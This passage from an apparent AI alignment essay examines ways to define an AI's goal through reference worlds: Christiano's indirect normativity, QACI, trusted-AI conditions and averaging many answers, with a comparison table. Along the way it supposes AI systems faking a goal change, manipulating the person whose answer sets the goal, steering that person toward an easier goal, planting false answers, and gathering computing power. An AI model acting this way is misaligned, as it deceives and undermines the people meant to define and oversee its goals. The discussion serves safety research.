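
The agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's own actions. The protection depends on this condition, and rivals could break it. If another company's AI reads the focal AI's code and cooperates only with systems that have a certain goal, the focal AI has a reason to change its goal, or appear to. A rival could also persuade the users to cancel an arrangement that was working well. The designers would have moved the decision back to people in the actual world, though the focal AI itself would normally have no reason to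 manipulate them.

### Sealing off the person who thinks

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) went much further in separating the person who answers from everyone else. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for defining a goal by a process that would find it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which criticises the proposal, describes the process as a mathematical model of one human brain that spends centuries in a specified environment reflecting on what is good. The focal AI's goal is whatever the person eventually comes up with.

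The result is exact even though nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to work out. The focal AI would have to act on its best guess and improve it over time. It would therefore have an incentive to collect computing power to find out its goal, as it would under QACI. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

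A sealed simulation contains no rival laboratories, wars or advertising campaigns unless its designers add them, and here they haven't. But the person inside could still build a dangerous AI. The simulation includes a very powerful computer, and someone with centuries to spend on a hard question will want its help. Suppose the person asks the computer to search all short programs for the one that gives the best advice about ethics, judged by how convincing the advice is. The search may well find a program that is very good at convincing people. If that program has aims of its own, it can try to sway the only person whose answer counts.

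QACI has the same weakness. The user's formula can call for a calculation of any length, and the user in the next round can read the result. A user could therefore consult a dangerous AI even if nobody launched one during the week.

The focal AI could also return by this route. A careful person inside would want to know what the focal AI would do with each possible answer, and the most accurate way to find out is to simulate it. Its simulated behaviour would then affect the answer, and if the focal AI recognised this, it could behave in whatever way made the person choose an easier goal. So the person should start without running any AI, including the focal AI, and should reconsider only after working out how to run one safely. Nobody outside can enforce this once the environment is fixed. Designers could provide a weaker computer, but that would slow progress on the question.

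Isolation may be a worse problem. No one has lived for centuries, let alone in isolation inside a simulation, so there is no evidence about what such a person would come to believe. The designers could include friends, libraries and regular returns to an earlier state of mind. Each addition would make the person's life more normal but also bring back some of the influences the simulation removed.

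Christiano later came to prefer a definition based on people in more ordinary circumstances. His main reason was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition as the earlier one. He also worried, though less, that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In his later version, the people live in the actual world with an AI that defends them, and say what they want their own future to be like. They can leave decisions to their later selves. Ideally, nobody involved could tell that their answers were helping to define a goal.

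People like these should be easier for an AI to predict, because it has to predict real people anyway. But a long series of handovers could still end with somebody in an unlikely and unfamiliar world. People who realise that something went wrong in their past may also keep quiet out of self-interest, because the AI would respond by steering towards a different future in which they never exist. Christiano acknowledged that he had no clear way to deal with this.

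The later version also gives up the sealed room's protection. Rivals are present, and people's answers are only as trustworthy as the AI defending those people. That may be a reasonable trade if it is easier to defend people for a few years than to work out what a simulated hermit would think after several centuries.

### Admitting only trusted AI

Designers could allow rival AIs into the reference world on condition that their developers used a method thought to be safe. People there would have experience with advanced AI and could use it to cure diseases and check arguments before writing their request. If the method worked, no rival would secretly write the request or kill the people meant to write it.

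If designers know a method that is safe enough for the focal AI, they should use it there and forget about the reference world. But a method might be good enough for assistants that answer questions and not for an AI that pursues an open-ended goal for decades. Designers could then fill the reference world with the assistants and use people's eventual answer for the more ambitious system.

If every project used the same method, their systems would tend to fail together. Suppose there are 20 advanced systems, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 64%. If they all use the same method and it has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that any are dangerous falls to 5%, but in that case all 20 are dangerous and none is left to help. If the focal AI uses the method too, the same flaw could give it the wrong goal.

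"Safe" also leaves open whom the AI serves, so the condition deals with hostile AI much better than with ordinary salesmanship. An assistant that carries out the archive company's wishes is well aligned with that company, and it will still recommend archive software. To prevent this, the designers would have to admit only systems that serve their users, and then decide how an assistant should treat a user who enjoys being flattered.

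As with the no-AI clause, designers would need to stipulate that every developer uses the method, because conditioning on universal use would favour worlds with a very strict government.

### Combining many answers

The goal doesn't have to depend on a single reference world. Leake expects the mathematical search in QACI to pick up some wrong answers, either because it accidentally lands on meaningless data or because hostile AIs planted them. She hopes that averaging will cancel out the accidental ones, since they point in no particular direction. She expects more trouble from planted answers, which all point the same way.

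Suppose the focal AI consults 100 reference worlds, and the answer from each scores every possible plan from 0 to 1. A rival has written the answer in ten of them, giving its own plan 1 and everything else 0. The other 90 answers are honest, and each gives the treatment 0.6 and the rival's plan 0. The treatment then averages 0.54 and the rival's plan averages 0.10, so the rival loses easily.

Now suppose the question is what to do with the next million years. The answer from each honest world gives a different plan a score of 1 and every other honest plan 0.05. An honest plan then averages 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 0.054. The rival's plan still averages 0.10 and wins, although 90% of the answers are honest. Averaging therefore works badly for ambitious goals, though it works well for modest ones.

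Leake suggests several changes to the counting, such as giving extreme scores less weight or giving each answer a limited number of votes. Limiting votes wouldn't help in the example if the honest worlds still spread theirs over many plans. She and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is supposed to reduce what one answer can gain by threatening the others, for example by demanding a disaster unless the rest make concessions. They mark this part of the definition as uncertain.

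Consulting more worlds helps only if they go wrong in different ways. A hundred worlds that start on launch day all contain the archive company, and its assistant will shift the vote in the same direction in nearly every one. Designers would do better to combine different kinds of reference world, with one answer taken within days of the off-event, one from QACI, one from old records and one from a world where AI research stalled. If all four answers were to treat the disease, it is hard to think of a single cause that would have corrupted them all, apart from a mistake in the focal AI's own model of people. If they disagreed, the focal AI could limit itself to whatever the answers had in common, which would probably not be much.

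The table compares these methods over a thirty-year period where the method allows one. "Loss of people" means that nobody is left to answer.

| Method | Loss of people | Pressure on people | Deliberate answer-writing | Time to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading within days | Very unlikely | Existing chatbots and the shock of the failed launch | Little time for it | Days |
| QACI | Extra copies of the user cover accidents | Low in a quiet week | Unsolved if an AI launches during the week | Decades, for one user |
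| Reading from the past | None | Only what people faced at the time | Only by forging records | None after the cutoff |
| Focal AI as guard | Lower, if the guard works | From the guard itself | Possible if even a few rivals get through | Decades |
| Sealed person | Breakdown in isolation | Isolation | Possible if the person builds or consults an AI | Centuries |
| Only trusted AI | Low, if the method works | Persuasion on behalf of whoever the AI serves | Low, if the method works | Decades, with AI to help |
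| Many worlds combined | Other worlds still answer | Cancels only if it differs between worlds | Weak when honest answers agree, strong when they scatter | Depends on the worlds |
| No-AI clause by conditioning | Much higher | From whatever disaster or ban stopped AI | None, if the clause also rules out hidden AIs | Decades, often in bad conditions |
| No-AI clause by stipulation | Ordinary risk, without AI | Ordinary politics, advertising and crises | None | Decades, with little knowledge of AI |
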